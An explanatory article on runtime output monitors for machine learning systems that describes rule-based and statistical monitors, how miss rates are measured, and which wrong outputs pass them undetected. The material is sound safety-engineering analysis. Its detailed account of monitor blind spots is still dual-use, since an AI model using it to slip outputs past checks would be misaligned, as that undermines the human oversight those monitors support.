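# Output monitors for machine learning systems and the errors they miss

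## What is an output monitor, and what counts as a miss?

An output monitor checks each output of a running machine learning model and either raises an alarm or stays silent. It is one kind of safety barrier, which is any component meant to stop an error from causing harm. If the monitor stays silent, the output goes to the person or system that uses it. If it raises an alarm, a fallback takes over: the machine stops, a person decides, or the system uses a default that does not depend on the model. Engineers also call output monitors checkers, safety kernels, safety bags or guardrails. The most serious mistake a monitor can make is a miss, which is a wrong output on which it stays silent.

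In a self-driving car, the monitored model might be a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. One simple monitor looks for flicker, since a pedestrian who vanishes and reappears between video frames is probably a detection error. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) found that when a monitor raises an alarm in a complex vehicle, the fallback is often to return control to the human driver or brake hard. But the driver may have no time to react, and an emergency stop on a motorway is itself dangerous.

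A radiology department has a different problem, because it cannot inspect the inner workings of the commercial products it buys. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) monitored a product for detecting bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. They trained five models for the same task and compared their answers with the product's. The radiologist can be more confident in the product's answer if all five models agree with it, and may set that answer aside and read the scan as usual if few or none do.

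*Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that the delivery company DoorDash built for its couriers. The chatbot writes answers from the company's help articles. A first check, which takes little compute, measures how closely an answer resembles the articles. If the resemblance is poor, a second language model checks whether the articles support the answer. If the answer fails, the chatbot can try again or a human agent can take over. DoorDash has since called this an early solution, but combining a model, a monitor and a fallback remains common.

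A monitor is needed because the correct answer is usually not available while the system runs. Software testers call this the oracle problem. As Ferreira and colleagues note, engineers get round it by recording data and labelling it later, which is too late for the output in question. Testing before release does not remove the need for a monitor. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) points out that tests cannot cover every edge case and that retraining a deployed model for each new kind of failure is impractical. Even a very good test gives only an error rate, and knowing that a model errs on 5% of cases does not tell a radiologist whether the scan on the screen is one of them. The model's own confidence is also a weak guide, because neural networks can be highly confident and wrong.

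The idea of a checker is much older than machine learning. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, trace it to 1834, when Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended that "separate and independent computers" repeat each calculation, preferably by different methods. Builders of the first electronic computers, whose parts failed often, ran components in pairs and compared the results. Randell's *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1978, first published in 1975) extended error detection and recovery from hardware breakdowns to remaining design mistakes. Its recovery blocks apply an acceptance test to the output of a single program. Avižienis explains that the rival approach, N-version software, looks for a consensus among several programs. DoorDash's check is an acceptance test, and the five radiology models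 are closer to N-version software. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, observe that engineers argued over N-version programming but accepted checkers as obviously good practice, plausibly because a checker is often simpler than the program it checks. They think engineers trusted checkers too much, and that checkers are at least as hard to assess as N-version software.

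### Where a monitor can sit

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) group monitors by whether they watch the operating conditions, the inputs, or the model itself. They built one of each kind for a model that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

Operating conditions are the circumstances engineers designed the system for, such as clear daylight or a certain range of approach angles. The conditions monitor in the landing experiment uses the aircraft's position and attitude, which sensors such as GPS would supply in flight, and does not use the image. It rejects any case outside fixed limits, for example when the aircraft is more than 3 nautical miles from the runway or has a roll of more than 10 degrees.

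An input monitor checks for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data the model was trained on. For the runway model, Dario and colleagues measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in every training image. Their monitor rejects a new image if any of the four values is extreme compared with the training set.

A monitor can watch the model itself by reading the model's internal values or its outputs. Dario and colleagues recorded the values in a late layer of the network when its detections were correct, drew boxes around those values, and treated any value outside the boxes as suspect. The flicker test and DoorDash's comparison with help articles also watch the model, since both examine its outputs.

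All of these count as output monitors here, because in each case an alarm keeps an output from being used. They differ in the evidence they use. A monitor of operating conditions or inputs can run before the model has produced anything, so it flags circumstances in which an error is more likely, and it will reject some outputs that would have been right. Only a monitor with access to the model's internals or outputs has evidence of how the model handled a particular case. Researchers also draw the boundaries between these types differently. Schotschneider and colleagues separate internals from outputs and leave out operating conditions, while Dario and colleagues argue that many published "out-of-distribution detectors" really monitor the model, because they read its internal values.

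Monitors are also either rule-based or statistical. A rule-based monitor checks a condition, written by people, that the situation or the output must satisfy, such as the limits on the aircraft's position. A statistical monitor instead uses a score learned from data and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Engineers can inspect and verify a rule, which makes rules attractive for operating conditions, but nobody knows how to write a useful rule for raw pixels or neuron values.

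### Counting misses

Every output falls into one of four categories, depending on whether it was wrong and whether the monitor raised an alarm. The monitor's task is to detect wrong outputs, so a wrong output is the "positive" event, and a miss is a false negative. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and 500 of them are wrong. The monitor misses 40% of the wrong outputs and raises an alarm on 10% of the correct ones.

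| | Output wrong | Output correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 300 (caught) | 950 (false alarms) | 1,250 |
| Silence | 200 (missed) | 8,550 | 8,750 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- The **miss rate** is the share of all wrong outputs on which the monitor stays silent: 200 of 500, or 40%. One minus the miss rate is the detection rate, here 60%.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of all correct outputs on which it raises an alarm: 950 of 9,500, or 10%.
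- The **acceptance rate** is the share of all outputs it lets through: 8,750 of 10,000, or 87.5%.
- The **false omission rate** is the share of silently passed outputs that are wrong: 200 of 8,750, or 2.3%.

The miss rate and the false omission rate have the same numerator, the 200 missed errors, but different denominators. The miss rate, 200 of 500, is the share of the model's errors that the monitor lets through, and an engineer needs it to judge how well the monitor works. The false omission rate, 200 of 8,750, is the chance that an output with no alarm is wrong, which matters to a user looking at such an output. Someone who mistook the false omission rate of 2.3% for the miss rate would think the monitor catches nearly every error, when it misses 40% of them.

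Most of the credit for the low 2.3% belongs to the model. Without any monitor the user would have faced a 5% chance of error, so silence has roughly halved it. If *e* is the model's error rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

false omission rate = *em* / (*em* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)).

If a monitor with the same 40% miss rate and 10% false alarm rate checks a model that is wrong 20% of the time, the false omission rate rises to 10%, even though the monitor catches the same share of errors.

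Published results often use yet another denominator. Fang and colleagues report that their five models failed alongside the product in 4% of cases. That is 138 scans out of all 2,919. The product was wrong on 592 scans, so if anything short of full agreement counts as an alarm, the miss rate is 23%. All five models agreed with the product on 1,617 scans, which makes the false omission rate 8.5%. Dario and colleagues likewise give their results as shares of all images: the runway model was wrong on 20.2%, errors that passed all three monitors made up 10.5%, and false alarms made up 31.1%. Converted to the rates defined above, the two studies look like this beside the constructed example:

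| | Constructed example | Brain-bleed product | Runway model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 5% | 20.3% | 20.2% |
| Miss rate | 40% | 23% | 52% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 36% | 39% |
| Acceptance rate | 87.5% | 55% | 59% |
| False omission rate | 2.3% | 8.5% | 18% |

In the runway column, the monitors discarded about 41% of the images, but the error rate among the rest fell only from 20% to 18%, because the monitors rejected correct outputs at almost the same rate as wrong ones. The radiology column somewhat overstates how well its monitor would perform in practice. Fang and colleagues treat many cases of partial agreement as no reason to raise or lower confidence, so a radiologist would see fewer alarms than the table assumes, and more errors would go unflagged.

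These figures also depend on what counts as wrong. Dario and colleagues accept a detection only if the predicted box and the true runway overlap by at least 70% (the area they share, divided by the area they cover together), while most applications use 50%. At 50%, some of their misses would count as correct outputs. A model that predicts a steering angle is always off by some amount, so, as Ferreira and colleagues note, somebody has to choose how large an error counts as a failure. Some evaluations score a monitor on whether it rejects out-of-distribution inputs, not on whether it catches wrong outputs. A model may handle those inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones, so a "false negative" in such a study is not necessarily a miss.

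Accuracy alone, the share of a monitor's verdicts that are right, is even less informative. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports accuracy above 95% for the guardrails that check a customer-service agent's answers for hallucinated (made-up) content. In the constructed example, a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 95%, while the monitor in the table, which catches 300 errors, would score 88.5%.

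### Two traps in the literature

Some papers instead count a correct prediction as the positive event. *Identifying Incorrect Classifications with Balanced Uncertainty* (2021) therefore calls a miss, a wrong prediction with low uncertainty, a "false positive". The formulas in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) use the same convention. Ferreira and colleagues count an error as the positive event, as does *HALT* (2026), on a detector of hallucinations in language models, where a missed hallucination is a false negative. The monitor in the constructed example therefore has a "false-positive rate" of 10% under one convention and 40% under the other.

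The confusion extends to a popular summary measure. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) treats correct predictions as positives and uses the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%. This is the miss rate when the threshold produces false alarms on 5% of correct outputs, so lower is better. Ferreira and colleagues treat wrong outputs as positives and list the true-positive rate at a true-negative rate of 95%. This is the detection rate at the same threshold, so higher is better, and it always equals 100% minus the miss rate.

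"Coverage" can also confuse readers because it has two meanings. Reliability engineers use it for the detection rate, the probability that a checker flags a failure given that one has occurred. Popov and Strigini define it this way. In selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer, coverage is the acceptance rate, the share of outputs whose confidence clears the threshold. The constructed monitor has a coverage of 60% in the first sense and 87.5% in the second. A stricter threshold raises the first and lowers the second, because the monitor catches more errors but accepts fewer outputs.

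Engineers sometimes use "coverage" in a broader sense. Dugan and Trivedi's *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (1989) defines it as the probability that a system recovers when a fault occurs, so both the alarm and the fallback have to work. If the monitor catches 60% of errors and the person who takes over corrects 90% of those, coverage in this sense is 54%.

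## Which wrong outputs pass a rule-based monitor?

A rule-based monitor passes every output that meets its condition, whether the output is right or wrong. Its miss rate is therefore the share of wrong outputs that meet the condition.

The share of errors a rule catches depends less on how many values it forbids than on how often the model's mistakes are among those values. Suppose a car's camera system reads speed-limit signs, and the only limits in town are 30 and 50. Engineers add a rule that raises an alarm if the system reports any other value in town. The system then misreads 100 signs there. In 30 cases it reports a forbidden value, such as 80, and the rule catches the error. In the other 70 it confuses 30 with 50, and the rule misses the error. The miss rate is 70%, although the rule has no bugs, raises no false alarms and forbids almost every number the system could report.

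### Rules for sensors and images

The road-sign rule is a range check. A format check is similar and might require a date to have a valid month. Both suit numbers and database fields better than raw images, which have no fixed format to check. Limits on operating conditions, such as the position limits in the runway experiment, let through any wrong output that the model produces in permitted conditions.

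Plausibility checks use knowledge of the physical world, for example that a pedestrian is not four metres tall or that a parked car does not jump across the street between two video frames. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, wrote a rule that raises an alarm when three detected vehicles overlap heavily. They call such rules model assertions, which are short functions that take a model's inputs and outputs and return a score for how serious an error looks, where zero means no alarm.

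Other model assertions compare outputs over time. The engineer supplies a way to tell which outputs refer to the same object, a list of attributes that should stay the same, and a time *T*. The rule then allows at most one change within *T* seconds. A car may enter the picture, but one that flickers (appears, vanishes and reappears within *T*) triggers an alarm. For a model that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, Kang and colleagues set *T* to 30 seconds because cardiology guidelines require at least that much signal for a diagnosis. These rules need frequent observations, and one driving dataset had only two frames a second, too few for the flicker rule.

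A cross-check compares detections from two sensors. In Kang and colleagues' sample code, the rule checks whether each object found by LIDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance, overlaps with an object detected by the camera. If it doesn't, at least one of the two models is wrong. The rule misses a pedestrian whom neither model detects. It also does not check objects that only the camera found, because the sample code goes through only the LIDAR's detections.

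Kang and colleagues checked 50 alarms from each of six rules by hand, and between 88% and 100% of them pointed to real model errors. The model was highly confident in some of these errors, around the 94th percentile of its confidence scores, so a monitor that flags only low-confidence outputs would have missed them. The percentages cover only outputs that set off an alarm. Kang and colleagues do not report a miss rate, which would require looking for errors in the remaining outputs.

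### What gets through

Range, format and size checks all pass wrong outputs that are plausible, such as a 30 read as a 50 or a van labelled as a car of about the same size.

Objects that the model never reported are even harder for a rule-based monitor to catch. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four errors an object detector can make: missing an object, reporting one that is not there, assigning the wrong class, and assigning the wrong size. The last three produce a detection that the monitor can check. A missed object gives size and position rules nothing to check, so the evidence has to come from another frame or another sensor.

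Comparing frames does not help if the error persists. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a car whose tracking software loses an object after nine missed frames in a row. Five more missed frames lead to a collision with a stopped car. At ten frames a second, the fourteen frames take 1.4 seconds. A flicker rule raises its alarm when the object reappears, so it can flag a harmless gap of three frames but raise no alarm during the fourteen that lead to the collision.

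Finally, a rule-based monitor misses hazards that nobody wrote a rule for. Cheng and colleagues concede that a formal specification of a perception system is usually incomplete. Kang and colleagues wrote their assertions for errors that developers had already noticed, such as flickering boxes, and a new kind of error has no rule until someone notices it.

### Measured miss rates

*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) compared rule-based and learned monitors on simulated insulin pumps. The pump controllers were conventional software, not machine learning models, but the monitors did the same job of judging each command before the pump carried it out. The researchers injected faults into the controllers in 8,820 simulated runs on each of two patient simulators. They counted a hazardous state as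 missed if no alarm came within a set time window before it.

One monitor used general medical guidelines, under which blood glucose should stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL, should not change too fast, and should return from extreme values within a set time. A second used context rules, which specify commands the controller must not issue in a given state. Zhou and colleagues tested the context rules with and without thresholds learned from simulated data.

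| Monitor | Miss rate, Glucosym simulator | False-alarm rate, Glucosym | Miss rate, T1DS2013 simulator | False-alarm rate, T1DS2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline rules | 32% | 2% | 0% | 99% |
| Context rules, thresholds not learned | 21% | 1% | under 1% | 5% |
| Context rules, learned thresholds | under 1% | about 1% | 2% | under 1% |
| Decision tree | under 1% | 8% | under 1% | 20% |
| Simple neural network | 3% | 5% | 45% | 1% |
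| Neural network for time series | 1% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

The guideline rules missed no hazards on the second simulator because they raised an alarm on nearly everything. The simple neural network was far better than the guidelines on one simulator but missed 45% of hazards on the other, so neither rules nor learned monitors were better overall. On Glucosym, learning the thresholds cut the context rules' miss rate from 21% to under 1% with the logic unchanged. Zhou and colleagues measured that lower rate on the kinds of fault they injected, which they also used to learn the thresholds. Even with so few misses, the monitor and its automatic corrections prevented only 54% of the hazards.

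Salvi and colleagues went further by using an algorithm to learn the rules. It sorted about 6,100 driving images into ten groups by weather, scene, time of day and image quality. Each group has a typical example and a readable rule for whether to treat the object detector as reliable when conditions resemble that example. The rules are "fuzzy" because an image can partly belong to a group. For two groups, the rule was to treat the detector as unreliable. The typical example of one was a dark, low-contrast city street on a clear night.

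Salvi and colleagues put those two conditions on a list of exclusions and tested the monitor on the remaining images. Their results, converted from shares of all images, show that the detector missed an object in about 41% of the images and that the monitor raised no alarm on about 96% of those. The monitor's false-alarm rate was about 2.5%. Only about 11 of the detector's errors were hazardous, meaning that it missed a car stopped directly ahead, and the monitor caught none of them. A neural network in the same comparison caught most of the hazardous errors but raised false alarms on 77% of the images.

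The monitor may have added little because weather and image quality are poor predictors of whether the detector will overlook a particular car. Salvi and colleagues argue instead that the detector already works reliably in the permitted conditions, but that is less likely given the errors in 41% of the images.

### Citations and unit tests

Rules can also check text and code. The simplest rule for text looks up a cited source in a database. This catches invented court cases and articles, but it does not check whether the source supports the claim. A chatbot's answer will pass if it cites a real article for a finding the article does not contain.

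For code, the usual rule is a unit test, which runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If the expected results are right, passing proves that the program works on the tested inputs. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for which AI agents write patches. In one problem, the code had to pass a database password to a function that accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches passed without converting the password to text, although a password stored as a number would break them.

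Yu and colleagues used a language model to write stronger tests, then reran 11,041 patches by the 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stronger ones. In a sample of 100 patches that failed, 47 contained faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but not the edge cases.

The 19.8% is a false omission rate, but the same data also give a rough miss rate. Thirty agents and 500 problems make 15,000 attempts, of which the original tests rejected 3,959. If all of those were wrong, the original tests missed 2,184 of 6,143 wrong attempts, or 36%. The true rate is higher if the original tests rejected some correct patches, which is likely. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes tests in the original SWE-bench so specific that they could reject correct fixes, and reports that flaws remained in the Verified set. The rate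 is lower if the new tests are too strict. Yu and colleagues corrected overly strict new tests in 53 problems. Even without those problems, 1,683 wrong patches passed the original tests.

The number of misses an audit finds depends on how thorough it is, so such counts are best read as minimums. UTBoost, an earlier tool for generating extra tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), one AI agent audited 20,375 programs and found 589 faulty ones that official tests had accepted. Five agents together found 906.

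Tests miss wrong outputs for several reasons. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a curve-fitting function whose test covers missing data in both variables at once, but not in only one. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) attributes 36.4% of the clearly wrong patches to faulty extra changes, and also cites vague problem descriptions as a cause. A test can also run the faulty line without detecting the fault. When Yu and colleagues added tests to reach more of the relevant code, the number of problems in which they exposed a wrong patch rose only from 190 to 198. Tests designed to reject deliberately flawed patches raised it to 251.

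Tests written by language models can make the opposite error and reject correct programs. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), such tests rejected 94–98% of wrong programs, a miss rate of 2–6%, but accepted only 4–44% of correct ones. About seven in ten of the test suites required incorrect behaviour. Running the tests on programs known to be correct exposes this problem. To find misses, *VeriContest* (2026) feeds deliberately wrong outputs to a formal specification, which must be revised if it accepts one.

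### Translating an answer into logic

Amazon sells a stricter kind of rule for chatbots that answer questions about company policies. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works:

1. A language model translates the policy document into logical rules, which people can inspect and correct.
2. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. They do this three times, and by default all three translations must agree.
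3. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, tests whether the conclusion must follow from the rules and premises. Only then is the verdict "valid".

In one example, a visitor over 65 asks whether $35.40 is enough to enter a park in the low season, and the chatbot answers no. The solver finds a counterexample in which the visitor buys discounted credits and gets in for about $35.34, so the answer does not get a "valid" verdict.

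This rule raises an alarm unless the solver can prove the answer, whereas most rules let an output through unless it breaks a condition. With perfect translations, it would never miss an error, but it would still raise many false alarms because the solver can fail to prove a correct answer.

An and colleagues tested the system on 563 question-and-answer pairs, three times each. It certified 10 of 558 wrong answers as valid, a miss rate of 1.8%, but certified only 169 of 1,131 correct answers. If every other verdict counts as an alarm, the false-alarm rate is 85%. Of the 179 answers it certified, 5.6% were wrong. With one translation instead of three, the miss rate was 4.8% and the system certified 28% of correct answers. The researchers made most of the wrong answers mechanically, for instance by deleting a condition, so the miss rate on a chatbot's natural mistakes may differ.

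In its launch announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), AWS also promises "provable assurance". The closest measure in the paper to the advertised 99% is soundness, which was 99.4%, while accuracy in the ordinary sense was 42.4%. Soundness is the share of all checked answers that were not wrongly certified, so a system that certified nothing would score 100%.

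The solver's proof covers only the translated statements, so a translation error can make its verdict wrong. One airline's policy denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but a later passage makes exceptions, including for passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation left out the exceptions, and the system flagged a correct answer about denied boarding as impossible. The system also certified 2 of 18 wrong answers about this policy before anyone corrected the rules. After several hours of human work, it certified none, but 18 is a small sample and the reviewers had used some of those answers while making corrections.

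Requiring three translations to agree helps only if the translators make different mistakes. If all three misread an ambiguous sentence the same way, they agree and the error passes. A correct verdict also does not prove that the translation was right. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks AI agents' proposed actions against a formal policy, cites work on mistranslations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged. Its own guarantees hold only relative to the formal policy and the inputs it trusts.

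### Why engineers still use rules

Rules are easy to inspect. None of the six assertions by Kang and colleagues needed more than 60 lines of code, including shared helper functions. Zhou and colleagues assume that a monitor much simpler than the controller is easier and cheaper to verify and to protect against tampering. Their context rules with learned thresholds ran in about a quarter of a millisecond, compared with roughly 31 to 33 milliseconds for the neural networks. A rule may even be simple enough to contain no faults. Schotschneider and colleagues note that an external monitor leaves the model unchanged, so adding one preserves any certification the model already has.

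Readable rules can also support a formal safety argument. Salvi and colleagues multiplied the detector's error rate in the permitted conditions, about 0.23 in this calculation, by the share of frames with a stopped car ahead, 0.0022. They made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that every such error causes a crash, which gives 0.00051 crashes per frame, or about one every three minutes at ten frames a second. The rate is high, but a safety reviewer can see how it was calculated and challenge each step.

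Verifying a rule shows that it does what its author intended, not that it catches most errors. A perfectly verified road-sign rule would still miss the 70% of misreadings in which the model mistakes a 30 for a 50. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it will never catch this mistake, and can add another check, such as a comparison with the speed limit on a digital map. But engineers have to collect and label the model's errors to learn how common the mistake is.

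## Which wrong predictions pass a statistical monitor?

A statistical monitor misses a wrong output whenever the output's score resembles that of a correct one. What the score measures determines which errors the monitor misses.

### Confidence

The cheapest score is the model's own confidence. A classifier, which assigns each input to one of several classes, calculates a raw number called a logit for every class. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

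*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The classifier answers with the most probable class, and the monitor raises an alarm if its probability is below a threshold. If a speed-sign classifier gives "30" a probability of 0.55 and "50" a probability of 0.45, a monitor with a threshold of 0.8 stops the output.

This score misses confident errors. Suppose somebody labelled worn "30" signs as "50" in the training data. The network learns to read such signs as 50 with high probability, so its probabilities don't distinguish these mistakes from its correct readings. Strange inputs can also produce confident errors. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, cite a finding that a common type of neural network is almost always highly confident far from its training data.

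They also put a threshold of 0.8 on five kinds of classifier and three sets of data: network traffic with intrusions, a control system with air and oil leaks, and software services with errors. Some kinds of attack, leak and error appeared only in the test data, so the classifiers had never met them. Converted to miss rates, the results look like this:

| Monitored model | Intrusions | Leaks | Service errors |
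|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest | over 99% | 100% | 90% |
| XGBoost | over 99% | 100% | 86% |
| Naive Bayes | over 99% | 81% | 85% |
| Logistic regression | 7% | 88% | 75% |

The decision tree always reports a probability of 1 because, by default, it keeps splitting the training data until each branch holds examples of a single class. No threshold can therefore separate its errors from its correct predictions. The monitor did nearly as badly on random forests and XGBoost, which combine many trees. With logistic regression on the intrusion data, it rejected 62% of all outputs, including about 52% of the correct ones, so it was less successful than it appears. With the same threshold and kind of model on the leak data, it rejected under 6% of outputs and missed most of the errors.

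Softmax also discards information, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In a two-class model, logits of 2 and 0 give a highest probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 12 and 10. The energy score, one of the signals that Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested, reflects the overall size of the logits as well:

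energy = −log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The energy is −2.1 in the first case and −12.1 in the second. Familiar inputs tend to produce large logits and therefore low energy, so a monitor flags inputs with high energy. It can catch an unusual input that a monitor based on the highest probability would accept. But an input that strongly activates the wrong class also has a large logit and low energy, so the worn 30 sign is still accepted.

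### Agreement between models

Engineers can also train a few networks for the same task, each from a different random start, and use the share that disagrees with the monitored model's answer as the score. To use less computing power, the monitor can instead run a single network several times on the same input, with a different random selection of neurons switched off each time (a technique called dropout), and measure how much the answers vary.

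Disagreement between networks reveals errors that depend on chance differences in training. If an image lies close to the border between 30 and 50, these differences lead some networks to read it as 30 and others as 50. Disagreement can't reveal an error that every network makes. All networks that learned from the mislabelled signs will read them as 50, so adding more such networks doesn't help. Dropout passes probably share even more errors, since they all use the same learned weights. Separately trained models can also fail together, as all five in the radiology example sometimes did along with the commercial product.

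### Distance and boxes

The layer just before a network's final decision holds a list of numbers, called features, that summarise the input. A distance monitor raises an alarm if these features are far from those the network produced in training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe the common version, known as the Mahalanobis distance. If *h* is the new input's features, *μ*(*c*) the average features of class *c* in training, and *S* their covariance (how much they vary, separately and together), then

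distance = the smallest value, over all classes *c*, of (*h* − *μ*(*c*))ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*(*c*)).

The covariance makes a deviation count for more if the training features barely varied in that direction.

A distance-based monitor misses an error if the input's features lie close to those of some class from training. This is often true of confident errors, because the network picks its answer from the same features. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. It had no class for dogs, so every answer about them was wrong. Yet the distance score had an AUROC of 0.537, meaning it rated a randomly chosen dog as more unusual than a randomly chosen image from the familiar classes only 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped.

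A better distance formula could not have fixed this, because the features of familiar and unusual images sometimes overlap. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of both, an advantage no real monitor has, and it still could not fully separate the harder sets. Where the features do differ, the monitor has to use the differences that matter. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC by over 10 points on average, but the directions that worked for one set of unusual images did worse on others.

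A box monitor uses ranges instead of distances. For each class, engineers record the lowest and highest value of every feature across the training images. The monitor raises an alarm if a new input has any value outside the range for the class the model chose. This method needs no threshold, but a box can include space with no training examples. If two features rise and fall together in training, the examples lie along a diagonal, leaving two empty corners of the box where a strange input can pass without an alarm. Engineers often draw several smaller boxes per class to reduce the empty space.

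A few odd training images can also stretch a box. One network that Guérin and colleagues examined misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and these tended to lie far from the rest of their class. When they left misclassified images out before drawing the boxes, average recall (the detection rate) across 54 tests rose from 0.75 to 0.77, a small but statistically significant gain. About 68% of alarms corresponded to real errors with or without those images. Dario and colleagues took the same precaution with their runway monitor.

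### A second model trained to predict failure

None of the scores described so far requires examples of the model's mistakes. Engineers with labelled data can collect such examples by running the monitored model on the data and marking each answer as right or wrong. They can then train a second model to predict the mark.

*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* points out that a very accurate network makes few or no mistakes on its training data, so a second model trained to predict its errors has little to learn from. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components*, train their monitor using deliberately degraded data. The monitor runs beside the original model and predicts the safety risk of each output. They tested it on public datasets of speed signs.

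A failure predictor can be expected to recognise only the kinds of failure in its training examples. If those come only from blurred or darkened images, it has no examples of sharp images that the network misreads. Wrong labels are worse, because if the worn 30 signs were labelled 50, the predictor would learn that reading them as 50 is correct.

### What a lower miss rate costs

All of these monitors except the boxes need a threshold, and no choice of threshold avoids both misses and false alarms if the scores of right and wrong outputs overlap. Suppose a higher score means more suspicion. The scores of right outputs follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and those of wrong outputs follow a curve of the same width whose centre is 1.5 standard deviations higher. The AUROC is then 0.86, so a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one 86% of the time. If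 *f* is the false-alarm rate and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, then

miss rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *f*) − 1.5).

For 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong, this gives:

| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 95 | 398 |
| 5% | 56% | 475 | 279 |
| 10% | 41% | 950 | 207 |
| 20% | 26% | 1,900 | 128 |
| 50% | 7% | 4,750 | 33 |

Even with an AUROC of 0.86, the monitor misses more than half of the errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. Raising that rate to 20% catches 151 more errors but adds 1,425 false alarms, or about nine for each additional error caught. To bring both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate down to 5%, the score curves for correct and wrong predictions would have to be 3.3 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99.

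Real scores can miss more errors than the curves suggest. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* reports results for four network designs, with the highest class probability as the score. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the score missed 33–45% of errors on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 59–66% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. One CIFAR-100 network had an AUROC of 0.85. Two normal curves with that AUROC would give a miss rate of 57%, but the measured rate was 66%. The network presumably made some of the extra missed errors with almost complete confidence.

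### Why calibration does not solve the problem

Engineers often respond to overconfidence by calibrating the model so that its confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the outputs to which it assigns 80% confidence. Calibration helps estimate how many errors to expect, but it doesn't necessarily help find them. For example, a model that is right on 80% of cases and assigns 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a monitor can't use those confidence scores to pick out the wrong answers.

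Temperature scaling, a popular method, divides all logits by the same number *T* before the softmax. A *T* above 1 moves the probabilities closer together and lowers confidence. In a two-class model, this doesn't change how the outputs rank by confidence, so an engineer who adjusts the threshold to match gets the same misses and false alarms as before. With more classes, the ranking can change a little. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* found that temperature scaling made error detection slightly worse when the researchers chose *T* in the usual way, on separate validation data. Even when they used the test data to choose the best *T*, the gain was negligible.

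Other methods change the training, and these can make errors harder to detect. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images. Label smoothing sets the target probability for the right class a little below 1. On one CIFAR-10 network, mixup reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.1 to 3.0 percentage points but lowered the AUROC for detecting errors by 3.8 points. Label smoothing lowered the AUROC by about 9 points. Both methods reduce overconfidence partly by lowering the network's confidence in its correct answers, which brings it closer to the network's confidence in its wrong ones.

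The harm does not show at every threshold. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the same network missed 45% of errors with ordinary training, 45% with label smoothing and 41% with mixup. False-alarm rates below 5% account for too little of the AUROC to explain a 9-point drop, so label smoothing must have done most of its damage at higher rates. Engineers would notice the damage if they accepted many false alarms in order to catch nearly every error.

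Training can also improve the separation. The same researchers trained networks to find "flat minima", settings of the weights at which small changes barely affect performance. This lowered the confidence of wrong answers while largely preserving that of right ones. It also improved calibration, which shows that calibration and error detection can improve together, though an engineer has to measure both.

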